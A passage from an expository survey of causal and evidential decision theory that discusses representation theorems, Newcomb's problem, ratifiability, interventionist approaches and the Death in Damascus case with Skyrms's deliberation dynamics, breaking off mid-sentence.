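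The mathematician Ethan Bolker gave Jeffrey's theory an axiomatic foundation that uses no lotteries from outside the agent's own beliefs. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, counts this as an advantage and asks why causal decision theorists can't use the same axioms. Preferences that satisfy the axioms fit Jeffrey's formula, so a two-boxer who trusts the predictor must violate at least one of them, and Armendt argues that it is the impartiality axiom.

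The Impartiality axiom concerns a test of whether two equally good, incompatible propositions are also equally likely. The agent joins each one, with "or", to a third proposition that is better or worse than both. If the two resulting disjunctions are equally good, the original propositions are equally likely. The axiom requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition she uses.

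Armendt's counterexample adds a small chance that the agent will receive 1,000 dollars tomorrow from an unrelated source. Two propositions are then worth 1,001,000 each:

- The predictor foresaw one box, she takes both, and there is no windfall.
- The predictor foresaw one box, she takes one, and there is a windfall.

Suppose she joins each to "the predictor foresaw two boxes". Armendt sees no reason to doubt that she would be indifferent between the results. Now suppose she instead joins each to "the predictor foresaw one box, she takes one, and there is no windfall". The results simplify to "the predictor foresaw one box and there is no windfall" and "the predictor foresaw one box and she takes one". She prefers the first, because she is more likely to gain an extra 1,000 by taking both boxes than from the windfall. Her preferences violate impartiality because she is indifferent in the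 first case but not in the second.

The example depends on her being indifferent in the first check, and Armendt gives no argument that she would be. He notes that Jeffrey and Skyrms had applied Bolker's approach to causal decision theory, but only by specifying the dependency hypotheses in advance. Armendt wanted a foundation that avoids outside lotteries and still identifies those hypotheses from the agent's preferences, but he did not yet have one in 1988.

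## Other representation theorems

Armendt wanted to derive both an agent's credences and her K-partition from her preferences. Other representation theorems assume more, such as beliefs about counterfactuals or preferences about interventions that nobody could carry out. Each needs something to serve the same function as Skyrms's cells, and it usually comes from the agent's causal beliefs or from the theorist who sets up the problem.

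### Gibbard's two conditions

Gibbard (1986), in *A Characterization of Decision Matrices that Yield Instrumental Expected Utility*, worked out when an ordinary table of acts, states and outcomes gives the values that Stalnaker had proposed. These are the values that he and Harper calculated from credences in counterfactuals. According to *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, he keeps Savage's axioms and adds two conditions on the states:

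- Definiteness of outcome: given any state, the agent is certain, for each act and each thing she cares about, whether it would come about if she did the act.
- Act independence: she is certain that each state is true if and only if it would be true if she did the act, whichever act that is.

If the states are definite, each one assigns a single outcome to each act. Her credence that act A would lead to outcome O is then the sum of her credences in the states that assign O to A. Gibbard and Harper's formula therefore becomes an average over states, weighted by P(S), of the outcomes A *would* have. Savage's table instead lists the outcome of doing A while S is true. Independence guarantees that S would still be true if she did A, so the two outcomes are the same.

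*Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles* (Blackwell 2023) retells an example of Joyce's that helps show why definiteness isn't enough. A man offers to "protect" a parked car for 10 dollars. People who refuse always find their windshields smashed, people who pay never do, and a new windshield costs 400 dollars.

| | Windshield broken | Windshield intact |
|---|---|---|
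| Pay | −410 | −10 |
| Refuse | −400 | 0 |

Refusing dominates paying in this table. If the driver is certain that the man will act as he always does, the states are definite, because in either state paying would cost her 10 dollars and refusing would cost her 400. But the states aren't independent of her act, since if the windshield is broken because she refused, it would have been intact had she paid. The table lists −410 as an outcome of paying, but paying would never lead to that outcome.

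The smoker's states "gene" and "no gene" have the opposite fault. Her choice doesn't affect them, but they don't settle whether she would get cancer. Skyrms allows her to use them because they fix her chance of cancer under each choice. Gibbard's conditions would require her to split them further, by whether she would get cancer if she smoked and whether she would if she refrained. If Lewis was right that there is sometimes no fact about how a chance process would have turned out, no further splitting can settle the outcome in those cases.

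If the agent in Newcomb's problem holds the contents of the box fixed, "full" and "empty" meet both conditions, and "right" and "wrong" fail both. If she holds the predictor's accuracy fixed instead, the results reverse, as they did with Armendt's test. Gibbard's conditions pick out the causal theorist's states only for someone who already reads the conditionals as causal theorists do.

Joyce accepts that the conditions refer to beliefs as well as preferences, but he objects that Gibbard takes over the problems of Savage's theorem, including its use of constant acts. Definiteness makes these acts harder to imagine, because the outcomes have to include everything the agent cares about. If the driver minds being cheated, one possible outcome is "I paid a man who would have done nothing". Savage's axioms require her to rank an act that has this outcome in every state, including states where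 the man would have smashed her windshield. Gibbard also inherits Savage's difficulty with small worlds.

### Joyce's supposition functions

Joyce builds on Bolker's theorem, which needs neither constant acts nor Fishburn's mitigators. He starts with two rankings, one of preferences under suppositions and one of confidence. The confidence ranking shows, for example, whether the agent thinks cancer is more likely on the supposition that she smokes than on the supposition that she refrains. He takes this ranking as given because he thinks that deriving beliefs from preferences alone requires implausibly rich preferences.

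Let Pᶜ(X) be the agent's credence in X on the supposition that C is true. Joyce calls this a supposition function if it meets three conditions:

- Coherence: for each C, the credences Pᶜ obey the probability calculus.
- Certainty: Pᶜ(C) = 1.
- Regularity: Pᶜ(X) is at least as high as P(X and C).

Regularity means that supposing C never takes probability away from a world where C is already true. Conditioning and imaging both satisfy this.

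The value of X on the supposition C is

Vᶜ(X) = Σ [Pᶜ(W and X) / Pᶜ(X)] × V(W)

which is Jeffrey's formula with suppositional credences. An act's value is its value on the supposition that the agent does it, Vᴬ(A) = Σ Pᴬ(W) × V(W). This formula works for any partition, so the theorem neither needs special cells nor selects any.

Joyce proves the theorem one supposition at a time. His first three axioms say that supposing something already certain changes nothing, that supposing C makes C certain, and that the usual laws of rationality apply under a supposition. Bolker's axioms then give the agent a credence function and a utility scale under each supposition. A fourth axiom, on comparisons of confidence across suppositions, fixes a unique supposition function.

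The remaining axioms align the utility scales for different suppositions. Suppose two prospects have utilities of 10 and 2 under supposition C, and are as good as prospects with utilities of 6 and 2, respectively, under supposition D. To align the scales, we must double every utility on the D scale and subtract 2. One of these axioms requires a complete outcome to be equally good under every supposition, and another requires comparisons between disjunctions to fit the agent's confidence in the disjuncts.

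To align all the scales, Joyce also has to assume that a chain of overlapping scales connects any two suppositions. He admits that the representation doesn't strictly require this, but thinks exceptions would be very odd. The assumption is much weaker than Fishburn's. The agent's scales given a deadly asteroid and given a thousand years of peace may not overlap, but if she considers both possible, her scale without any supposition overlaps with each and connects them.

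If both rankings satisfy the seven axioms, exactly one supposition function fits them, and the utilities are unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

### One theorem for two theories

The theorem covers both evidential and causal decision theory. For the evidential theory, Joyce adds an axiom that makes Pᶜ(X) equal the conditional credence P(X/C) whenever C has nonzero credence. For the causal theory, he suggests tying confidence under a supposition to confidence in counterfactuals. If there is always a fact about what would happen, the agent should find X on the supposition that C at least as likely as Y on the supposition that D exactly when she is at least as confident in "if C were true, X would be" as in "if D were true, Y would be". Causal theorists can add stronger constraints to suit their views of causation.

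The three conditions don't settle whether taking one box or both is better in Newcomb's problem. In the four-world version with a 90% accurate predictor, the agent had a credence of 0.45 in "one box, full" and 0.05 in "one box, empty". By regularity, her credence in a full box on the supposition that she takes one can be anything from 0.45 to 0.95. On the supposition that she takes both, it can be anything from 0.05 to 0.55. Conditioning gives 0.9 and 0.1, and imaging gives 0.5 and 0.5. The conditions exclude a wishful thinker who becomes certain of the million on the supposition that she takes one box. But taking one box can still be worth anything from 450,000 to 950,000, and taking both can be worth anything from 51,000 to 551,000.

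Joyce presents this as a merit, in keeping with his view that the two theories share an account of value. His immediate aim was to remove the advantage that Bolker's theorem gave the evidential theory. He succeeds, which should settle Eells's worry about foundations. Joyce's theorem also helps evidential theorists. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent who is certain that she will take both boxes can't assign a news value to taking one, because conditional credences are undefined when the condition has a credence of 0. Joyce's version allows conditional credences even then, so she can still rank taking one box as better news.

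A foundation that supports both theories can't be a reason to prefer either. This is arguably true of every representation theorem, since Savage's doesn't determine how likely rain is. But people who disagree about rain usually have different evidence, whereas one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about all the facts of Newcomb's problem and still disagree about what is rational. A theory of rational choice should address that disagreement. Joyce asked where causality comes into Armendt's theory, and the same question applies to his own, where it comes in through the constraint on confidence, which the other axioms neither imply nor exclude.

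### Recovering a causal model from preferences

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, try to derive an agent's causal beliefs from her preferences. They use causal models of the kind Judea Pearl developed, in which equations relate variables. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and a full list of those values is a context. Endogenous variables depend on the context and on one another. An intervention sets some endogenous variables directly and leaves the equations for the others in place.

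Their example is a simplified Federal Reserve that can set interest rates high or low. High rates keep inflation low, but they reduce employment unless economic growth is high. Growth is exogenous. High employment is worth 2 and high inflation is worth −1.

| | Growth high | Growth low |
|---|---|---|
| Set rates high | 2 | 0 |
| Set rates low | 1 | 1 |

If g is the bank's credence that growth is high, setting rates high is worth 2g and setting them low is worth 1, so the bank should set them high if g is more than 1/2.

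Halpern and Piermont ask when we can work backwards from preferences to the model. The agent ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if growth is high, set rates high; otherwise set them low". They detect a causal belief by looking for indifference. If the bank thinks that high rates would bring low inflation, it should be indifferent between setting rates high and setting rates high while also forcing inflation to be low. They state five axioms:

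- Cancellation: suppose two lists of actions contain the same interventions, equally often, in every situation. If each action but the last on one list is at least as good as its counterpart, the last action on the other list must be at least as good as its own counterpart.
- Model uniqueness: in each context, the agent takes at most one assignment of values to the other variables seriously.
- Definiteness: under any intervention, there is some value that each remaining variable would take.
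- Centeredness: setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- Recursivity: causal influence never runs in a loop.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some causal model, with a probability for each context and a utility for each outcome, represents them as maximising expected utility. The model is unique in the contexts she takes seriously if her preferences also satisfy a stronger form of definiteness, which requires exactly one value to pass the indifference test. Otherwise, if she doesn't care whether a variable equals 1 or 2, we can't tell from her preferences which value she expects an intervention to produce.

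Halpern and Piermont replace the partition with contexts, which they treat as Savage's states. Each context, together with the equations, determines the result of every intervention. In this respect contexts resemble Lewis's dependency hypotheses, but they aren't derived from the agent's preferences. Whoever builds the model decides beforehand which variables are exogenous, and the right choice depends on whose decision the model represents. Interest rates, for example, are endogenous for the Federal Reserve but exogenous for a company that wants a loan.

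The agent is certain of the equations themselves. To model a bank that doubts whether interest rates affect inflation, Halpern and Piermont suggest adding an exogenous variable that switches the effect on or off, which is Skyrms's solution for the smoker. They acknowledge that this approach may not suit applications with a fixed set of variables, and they conjecture that dropping model uniqueness would allow for such doubts directly.

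The theorem can identify the equations but not the credences. Suppose the bank's credence in high growth is 1/2. If we lowered it to 1/3 and multiplied every utility by 1.5 in the high-growth context and by 0.75 in the low-growth context, each action would keep the same expected utility. The theorem permits this because an outcome includes the values of the exogenous variables, so utilities can vary with the context in any way.

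### When the agent controls only her act

Most of the interventions that Halpern and Piermont's agent ranks are beyond anyone's control. The Federal Reserve can't set employment directly, and someone facing Newcomb's problem can't set the prediction. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, also assumes preferences about interventions on every variable, but pairs each intervention with a bet on the variables it doesn't set. On this definition, education causes earnings if changing someone's education while holding everything else fixed would change how the agent bets on that person's earnings. Schenone distinguishes bets on a man known to have earned a degree from bets on a man forced to get one, which is the difference between conditioning and intervening. The axioms yield a unique graph with arrows from causes to effects.

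*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a survey, contrasts these results with a 2025 theorem by Andrew Ellis and Heidi Thysen. Their agent controls one variable and cares about one outcome. In the simplest case, we know her utilities, her choices follow a particular random pattern, and her causal graph has no variable with two causes that aren't directly linked. Her choices then reveal the graph only up to a kind of equivalence. Roughly, equivalent graphs have the same variables influencing both her act and something else, and the same shortest causal paths to the outcome from her act and from those variables. Her situation is closer to that of an agent whose act someone has predicted, and the theorem shows how much of the detail in the others comes from hypothetical interventions. The survey adds that none of these theorems is yet practical for experiments.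 The ones with unrestricted interventions need too many choices, and Ellis and Thysen assume that people fit causal models to data without mistakes.

### Gambles that depend on the act

Blackwell asks whether a framework that normally assumes states are independent of acts can represent acts that influence states. In this framework, a gamble assigns a gain or loss to each world, and an agent finds it desirable if she prefers it to the status quo. She can have imprecise credences, represented by a set of credence functions instead of one. She prefers one act to another if every function in the set favours the first.

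One way to represent acts is to keep the gambles that reflect the agent's current beliefs and find a suitable gamble for each act. Blackwell proves that this works only if the theory's way of supposing acts is a form of imaging, following a result by Snow Zhang. With imaging, the values the act would have in the various worlds form a gamble that doesn't change with the agent's credences.

Unlike the value of a fixed gamble, the news value of an act is not linear in the agent's credences. Suppose that on one credence function the agent takes one box with probability 0.9, and the box is certain to be full if she does. On another, she takes one box with probability 0.1, and the box is certain to be empty if she does. The news value of taking one box is 1,000,000 on the first function and 0 on the second. A fixed gamble with those two values would be worth 500,000 on an equal mixture of the functions.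 But on that mixture, the probability that the box is full given that she takes one box is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so the news value of taking one box is 900,000.

Blackwell's other method covers any rule for supposing acts, evidential or causal. It gives every act the same made-up probability and uses the suppositional credences within each act. If the extortionist breaks 10% of the windshields of drivers who pay and 90% of those of drivers who refuse, paying is worth −50 and refusing −360. With two acts, the representation halves both figures, which leaves their order unchanged. The resulting gambles represent the theory's recommendations rather than the agent's beliefs. They also don't provide a foundation for the rule, because Blackwell has to know the rule before constructing them.

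An agent can even be unsure which rule to use. Blackwell lets her prefer an act only if every rule she considers favours it, given every credence function in her set. If her rules are conditioning and imaging, she has no preference in Newcomb's problem.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, start from complete lists of what would happen under each option, the same lists used as cells in the four-cell version of Newcomb's problem. The agent ranks lotteries over combinations of an option and a list, and the standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern give her a utility for each combination. She can therefore care about what would have happened under the other options, as a doctor might think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let one die by withholding it. An additional axiom reduces the theory to ordinary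 utilities.

For an agent who does care, it matters which lists she considers possible, not just how likely each outcome is under each option. Koch and colleagues discuss an example from critics of such utilities, in which one revolver kills with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7. The agent gets 1 unit for choosing the first revolver when only it would have spared her, and half a unit for choosing the second when only it would have. If the outcomes are independent, the first is worth 5/42 and the second 3/42, so she prefers the more dangerous gun. If instead the second would spare her whenever the first would, the first is worth 0 and the second 1/84, so her preference reverses, although each gun is as deadly as before. Gibbard and Harper's formula can't capture this difference if it assigns value only to the outcome that occurs. Lewis's V(A and K) can, because it assigns value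 to the act together with the whole list. Koch and colleagues take the lists as given, so their theorem doesn't determine which ones belong in Newcomb's problem.

### What the theorems can support

Philosophers have tried to use representation theorems to define credences and utilities in terms of preferences, and to show that a rational agent maximises expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems can do neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explain part of the difficulty. An agent's preferences might satisfy Savage's axioms without having much to do with what she believes or wants, and a different formula might describe her thinking better. Even so, according to the notes, the expected utility formula may be the best explanation of her preferences.

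This reply is less convincing when the question is what an agent believes about causes. One example is a one-boxer who holds the predictor's accuracy fixed. If she has been predicted to take both boxes and the predictor is right, she thinks that taking one box would have meant a full box. She is therefore indifferent between taking one box and taking one box while someone also fills it. By Halpern and Piermont's test, she believes that her choice fills the box. She may sincerely deny this and say that she merely thinks it rational to reason as if the predictor were right. We have to use what she says about causes to decide between these interpretations, and a foundation in preferences was supposed to make that kind of evidence unnecessary.

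The theorems establish that causal decision theory is as coherent as its rival. An agent can also use them to check her states. The driver who applies Gibbard's conditions will find the mistake in her table, provided she knows that paying would save her windshield. But she can't learn that from the theorems, and someone in Newcomb's problem can't learn from them that he should hold the contents of the box fixed instead of the predictor's accuracy.

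## Evidential and interventionist alternatives

An agent has to decide what to hold fixed only if her act is evidence about something it doesn't influence. If acts never gave such evidence, Jeffrey's formula would agree with Skyrms's and Lewis's, and she could use any states she liked. Some philosophers have argued that rational or free choices don't give such evidence. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey thought that an agent who knows her own mind already has any evidence her act could give her. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), treated a free choice as an outside interference that breaks the link between an act and its usual causes.

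### Eells's defence

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains Eells's idea by imagining an agent in Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle if and only if the closed box is full. Once she has noticed whether the tickle is there, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box.

Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute for the tickle. Something must influence both her choice and the prediction, or the predictor couldn't do so well. Eells assumed that this common cause works on a rational person by giving her beliefs and desires that make one act seem best. If she knows those beliefs and desires, her act can't tell her anything more about the common cause, or about the prediction. Let R describe her beliefs and desires. Then

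P(full/one box and R) = P(full/two boxes and R)

Because this credence is the same for both acts, taking both boxes has a news value 1,000 higher than taking one. She should therefore take both, as causal theorists say. She reaches this result by introspection, without a K-partition.

Eells left it unclear when she acquires this self-knowledge. Jeffrey's answer was that people act on the credences they have at the end of deliberation, but Skyrms showed that an evidential deliberator may never get that far. Let d be P(full/one box) − P(full/two boxes). Then

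V(one box) − V(two boxes) = 1,000,000d − 1,000

so one box has the higher news value as long as d is more than 0.001. Skyrms assumed that an agent leans towards whichever act currently has the higher news value, and that d shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act. If she starts out undecided, d is large and she leans towards one box. As she becomes nearly certain of taking it, d falls to 0.001, the acts tie, and she gets stuck.

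Huttegger replies that a sophisticated agent wouldn't stop thinking at a tie, because any remaining correlation means she may have more to learn about her own reasons. In his model, d keeps shrinking whichever way she leans, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. He accepts that this fails if she believes the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find out herself.

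Lewis granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should guide partly rational people too. Huttegger answers that we should compare the best versions of evidential and causal decision theory, and that causal decision theory is also demanding because it requires people to weigh every relevant causal relationship.

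### Ratifiability

Jeffrey's other proposal relies on the difference between deciding on an act and performing it. An act is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has decided on it, performing it has at least as high a news value as performing any alternative.

Suppose the predictor foresees decisions with 90% accuracy. Once the agent supposes that she has decided on an act, her credence that the closed box is full no longer depends on what she then does. So whichever act she supposes she has decided on, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more than taking one, as it was with Armendt's conditional preferences. Only two-boxing is therefore ratifiable, and Jeffrey can show this with conditional credences alone.

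Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, points out that Eells and Jeffrey in effect use the same method. Both condition on a suitable variable, such as the agent's reasons or her decision, to remove the misleading correlation that a confounder produces between act and outcome.

### Armendt's reply

Armendt argues that neither proposal makes causal decision theory unnecessary, because an agent can fail to carry out her decision. He uses Bas van Fraassen's example of two prisoners who think alike. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. But either might decide to inform and then stay silent, or the reverse, and these slips are correlated even though neither prisoner influences the other. The slips don't come from the prisoners' beliefs and desires, so knowing those beliefs and desires doesn't remove the correlation. One prisoner's silence is therefore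 still evidence that the other stays silent, and evidential decision theory can still recommend it.

Stern describes a similar version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor also foresees whether the agent will follow through on her decision. If the predictor is 90% accurate about what she finally does, whatever she has decided, then even after she decides to take both boxes, taking one has an expected value of 900,000 and taking both has an expected value of 101,000. One-boxing therefore becomes ratifiable instead of two-boxing. Jeffrey later acknowledged that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases".

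In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) defend the evidential theory by appealing to the nature of rational deliberation. Armendt reports that they require an agent to believe that the direction of any slip is random with respect to the outcome. They hold that an agent who thinks her act will match the outcome however she deliberates shouldn't regard her problem as one for decision theory. Armendt agrees about that extreme case, but argues that someone whose hand occasionally slips still has good reason to deliberate, and that the evidential theory can give her bad advice. This seems right, since a small chance of failure doesn't make a decision pointless.

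Eells also thought causal decision theory needed to be supplemented with self-knowledge, and William Harper thought it needed a test for ratifiability. Armendt discusses their example of a predictor who has forecast only whether the agent will choose C.

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

If f is her credence that the forecast was C, then A, B and C are worth 1 + 4f, 3 − f and 2 + 2f respectively. Causal decision theory favours B if f is below 1/3, C if f is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A if f is above 1/2. But if the predictor is very accurate, only B is ratifiable. If she supposes that she chooses A, she should expect the forecast "not C", which makes B better, and if she supposes that she chooses C, she should expect the forecast "C", which makes A better.

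Eells and Harper concluded that B is the right answer. Armendt thinks that an agent who starts with f at 0.6 should simply choose A. If she notices where her deliberation is heading, she should use that new evidence, but she can do so by applying the causal formula again. He admits that the disagreement comes down to intuitions about such cases.

### Whether Newcomb's problem is a decision

Jeffrey, in *Decision*, eventually took a different approach and denied that Newcomb's problem is a genuine decision problem. In an ordinary decision, he argues, an agent's credences in the states given each act stay constant while her credence in the act changes. But the description of a Newcomb problem can rule this out by giving her too much information. Suppose her credence that the box is full is 0.9 given one box and 0.1 given both, and her credence that she takes one box is 0.9 given that it is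 full. By the probability calculus,

P(one box)/P(two boxes) = (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 1

so she must think the two acts equally likely. She can't make up her mind without changing at least one of the three numbers.

Jeffrey thinks the agent's credence in each act, given the hidden state that influences both her and the predictor, stays constant. She is finding out what she is already committed to more than she is deciding. But the calculation doesn't apply to the standard problem, which gives only the first two numbers and lets the third vary as she deliberates. And even if she isn't strictly deciding, she may still want to know which act is wiser. Jeffrey thinks a smoker who believed the gene story would be foolish to quit.

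### Fixing a computer

Vassend's main objection uses a case with no predictor or hidden cause. Suppose your computer works most of the time, you know nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave it alone, because that won't affect how well it works, while tinkering will probably make it worse.

Conditional credences can't represent the belief that tinkering with a computer affects whether it will work but leaving it alone doesn't. Suppose your credence that it will work is 0.9 if you leave it alone and 0.5 if you tinker, and your credence that you will tinker is 0.2. Your overall credence that it will work is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Leaving it alone appears to raise the probability from 0.82 to 0.9, although you think it changes nothing. The overall credence is a weighted average of the two conditional credences, so if leaving it alone made no difference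 to your credence, tinkering couldn't either. The same is true after conditioning on confounders. In a causal model, by contrast, doing nothing leaves the system as it is, and tinkering changes it.

The evidential theorist still gets the right answer, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. Vassend objects to the theorist's reasons for that answer. He adds that if evidential theorists can justify their conditional credences in any way they like, including by causal reasoning, there is no difference between the two theories. That is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to do without causal notions, but it doesn't show that Jeffrey's formula gives bad advice.

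### Choices as interventions

Glymour and Meek keep Jeffrey's formula but have the agent condition on an intervention that sets her act from outside. In their causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition to take one box or two influences both her act and the prediction. The intervention removes the arrow from her disposition to her act.

| | Causes of the act | Causes of the contents |
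|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | disposition → act | disposition → prediction → contents |
| After the cut | free choice → act | disposition → prediction → contents |

In both cases, the act and the contents together determine the payoff. Glymour and Meek rely on the causal Markov condition, which roughly means that two variables are independent unless one influences the other, they share a cause, or we have conditioned on a common effect. After the cut, only the payoff connects the act to the contents, and the agent hasn't yet learned the payoff.

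Let D be the disposition, A the act, and F the contents. Before the intervention, the probability of a combination is P(D) × P(A/D) × P(F/D). The intervention deletes P(A/D). Suppose the agent thinks the two dispositions equally likely, always acts on her disposition, and faces a predictor who reads dispositions with 90% accuracy. Her credence in a full box given that she takes one box is then 0.9 before the intervention and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 after it. With the second value, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000, as with imaging. Huber proves in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that in causal models without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are always imaging probabilities.

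We can also write the calculation as a K-expectation, with dispositions as the cells:

U(A) = Σ P(D) × Σ P(F/A and D) × V(A and F)

The graph has no arrow from the act to the contents, so P(F/A and D) equals P(F/D). The direct causes of the act serve as Skyrms's cells.

According to Glymour and Meek, causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether a decision is an intervention, not about the principles of rational choice. Christopher Hitchcock has endorsed their proposal but, according to Vassend, warns that an intervention isn't an event in the original probability space. If so, the agent can't literally condition on the intervention and has to switch to a new set of probabilities.

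### Doubts about intervening

An agent in Newcomb's problem has little reason to think that she is intervening, because the predictor has foreseen the choices of people like her. Stern suggests in reply that she should ignore the possibility that she isn't intervening, because only an intervention is a genuine choice and the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices.

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, finds this too demanding. A robot whose program fully determines its choices still needs a decision theory. If random electrical fluctuations in an agent's muscles sometimes made her take one box, they would count as interventions in the technical sense, even though she has no control over them. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, considers agents who are unsure whether they are intervening, and argues that the most natural way to extend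 Glymour and Meek's framework to such agents fails.

An agent's choice can be evidence about things it doesn't influence, even when she is sure that she is intervening. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern imagines an oracle who tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking and a genetic condition can both cause low weight, but the condition is more dangerous. Given the oracle's news, freely choosing to smoke is evidence against the condition, so she has a reason to smoke under Jeffrey's formula, although smoking can't change the baby's genes. Stern proposes a new way of updating on such evidence.

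Uncertainty about chances has a similar effect in more ordinary cases. Suppose that on one hypothesis, the agent's freely choosing to smoke and her getting cancer each have a chance of 0.9, and on another, each has a chance of 0.1. The two are independent on each hypothesis. If she finds the hypotheses equally likely, her credence in cancer is 0.5. But if she supposes that she freely chooses to smoke, her credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and her credence in cancer rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

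Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, responds with a variant of Lewis's theory. In Schwarz's formulation, the cells K are causal models:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(O/do(A) and K) × V(O)

Here do(A) stands for an intervention that brings about A. As in Skyrms's formula, the unconditional weights leave out any evidence the choice gives about the cells. But the theory again uses a causal partition, which Glymour and Meek's approach had seemed to make unnecessary.

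Schwarz first concluded that interventions were redundant, because the agent could use one model in which the closed box is certainly full and another in which it is certainly empty. In *IDT again*, Schwarz reconsiders, because standard causal models don't allow arrows that make no difference to the probabilities, as the arrow from prediction to contents would if the box were certain to be full whatever the prediction was. If the predictor's success rate is known, a standard graph therefore gives Newcomb's problem only one model, in which the act is still evidence about the contents unless it counts as an intervention.

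In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to rescue the original proposal by arguing that, just before a genuine choice, every option must have the same chance. If both hypotheses give the choice to smoke a chance of 0.5, choosing to smoke is not evidence for either hypothesis, and the credence in cancer stays at 0.5. Stern doesn't settle whether real choices meet this condition, and people with strong habits seem to be counterexamples.

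### Glymour's complaint

Glymour's blog primer, *Causal Decision Theory and Conditioning*, dismissed the partitions of Lewis, Skyrms and others as "vague or ad hoc or infeasible". Causal graphs do better on some of these points. Once an agent has drawn a graph, it is clear which variables can serve as cells. She can also leave out many causes, as long as they are independent of the ones she includes. She doesn't need to know, for instance, what her disposition to take one box consists of.

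An agent still needs to know where the arrows in the causal graph go. Glymour concedes in the primer that treating a choice as free doesn't help when acts influence states. Someone who wonders whether smoking causes cancer has to find out either the total effect of smoking or which states make a difference. Glymour complains that philosophers have neglected how people could learn this. Hitchcock has explored whether a theory of decision could be prior to probabilistic causation and explain its structure. If so, an agent couldn't use a causal graph as an independent guide to what is rational.

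In Newcomb's problem, an agent's credences alone don't determine the causal graph. Suppose she draws arrows from "act" and "the prediction is right" to "contents", and treats those two causes as independent. If her credence is 0.9 that the prediction is right and 0.5 in each act, this graph fits her credences as well as the one with the disposition. But no arrow leads into the act, so intervening on it removes no arrows, and the expected value is 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both.

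An experiment could distinguish the two graphs. After the prediction, someone could toss a coin for each player, with a result the predictor can't foresee, and make the player take one box or two depending on how it lands. If half the players are disposed to take one box, the first graph implies that those made to take one box will find it full half the time, while the second implies 90%. Few people would expect the second graph to be right, and this gives causal theorists a reason for their choice that a bare list of states doesn't provide. A one-boxer can accept this and still point out that the predictor foresees her decision, unlike the coin toss.

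## Predictors who can err

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whether the closed box is full or empty. In other problems with a predictor, no act is best in every cell. The agent then also needs credences in the cells, and these can change as she leans towards one act or the other, so she may not know what to do even with the right cells.

### Death in Damascus

The standard example is a story that Gibbard and Harper adapted from an old tale. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death relies on an appointment book written weeks earlier from very reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book lists the city he is in.

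The cells are "the book says Aleppo" and "the book says Damascus". The man can't change the book now, and each cell together with an act determines whether he lives. The cells also pass Armendt's preference-based test. If the man supposes that the book says Aleppo, going there looks no worse to him when he also supposes that he goes.

Suppose the book is right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses, survival is worth 10, and travelling to Aleppo costs 1.

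| | Book says Aleppo | Book says Damascus | News value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Neither act dominates. Let x be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book says Aleppo is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x, so

U(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.8x) − 1 = 8 − 8x

U(Damascus) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 1 + 8x

If he is sure he will stay, Aleppo is worth 8 and Damascus 1. If he is sure he will go, Damascus is worth 9 and Aleppo 0. The two are equal only when x, his probability of going, is 7/16, where each is worth 4.5. Evidential decision theory avoids this instability because the news values don't depend on x, and it favors staying, which has the higher news value.

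### Skyrms's dynamics of deliberation

Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), treats the man's changes of mind as steps in a process, which Harper explains in *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993). The agent starts in a state of indecision, which is a set of credences in her possible acts. Its value, called the status quo, is the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by those credences. At each stage she calculates the expected utilities, shifts her credences towards the better acts, and adjusts her credences in the cells to match.

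Skyrms required the rule for shifting credences to "seek the good", which means that it may raise the credence of an act only if that act is better than the status quo, and must raise the total credence of all such acts. A deliberational equilibrium is a state that further deliberation would leave unchanged. For the man in Damascus, a rule that seeks the good has only one equilibrium, x = 7/16.

Skyrms mostly used two rules. The Darwin rule, from evolutionary game theory, multiplies the credence in each act by the act's expected utility divided by the value of the status quo. The Nash rule, which the online simulator *Deliberation Dynamics* also uses, adds to the credence in each act any amount by which the act's expected utility exceeds the value of the status quo, then rescales the credences so that they add up to 1. If the man starts at x = 0.5, his credence in going to Aleppo changes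 as follows.

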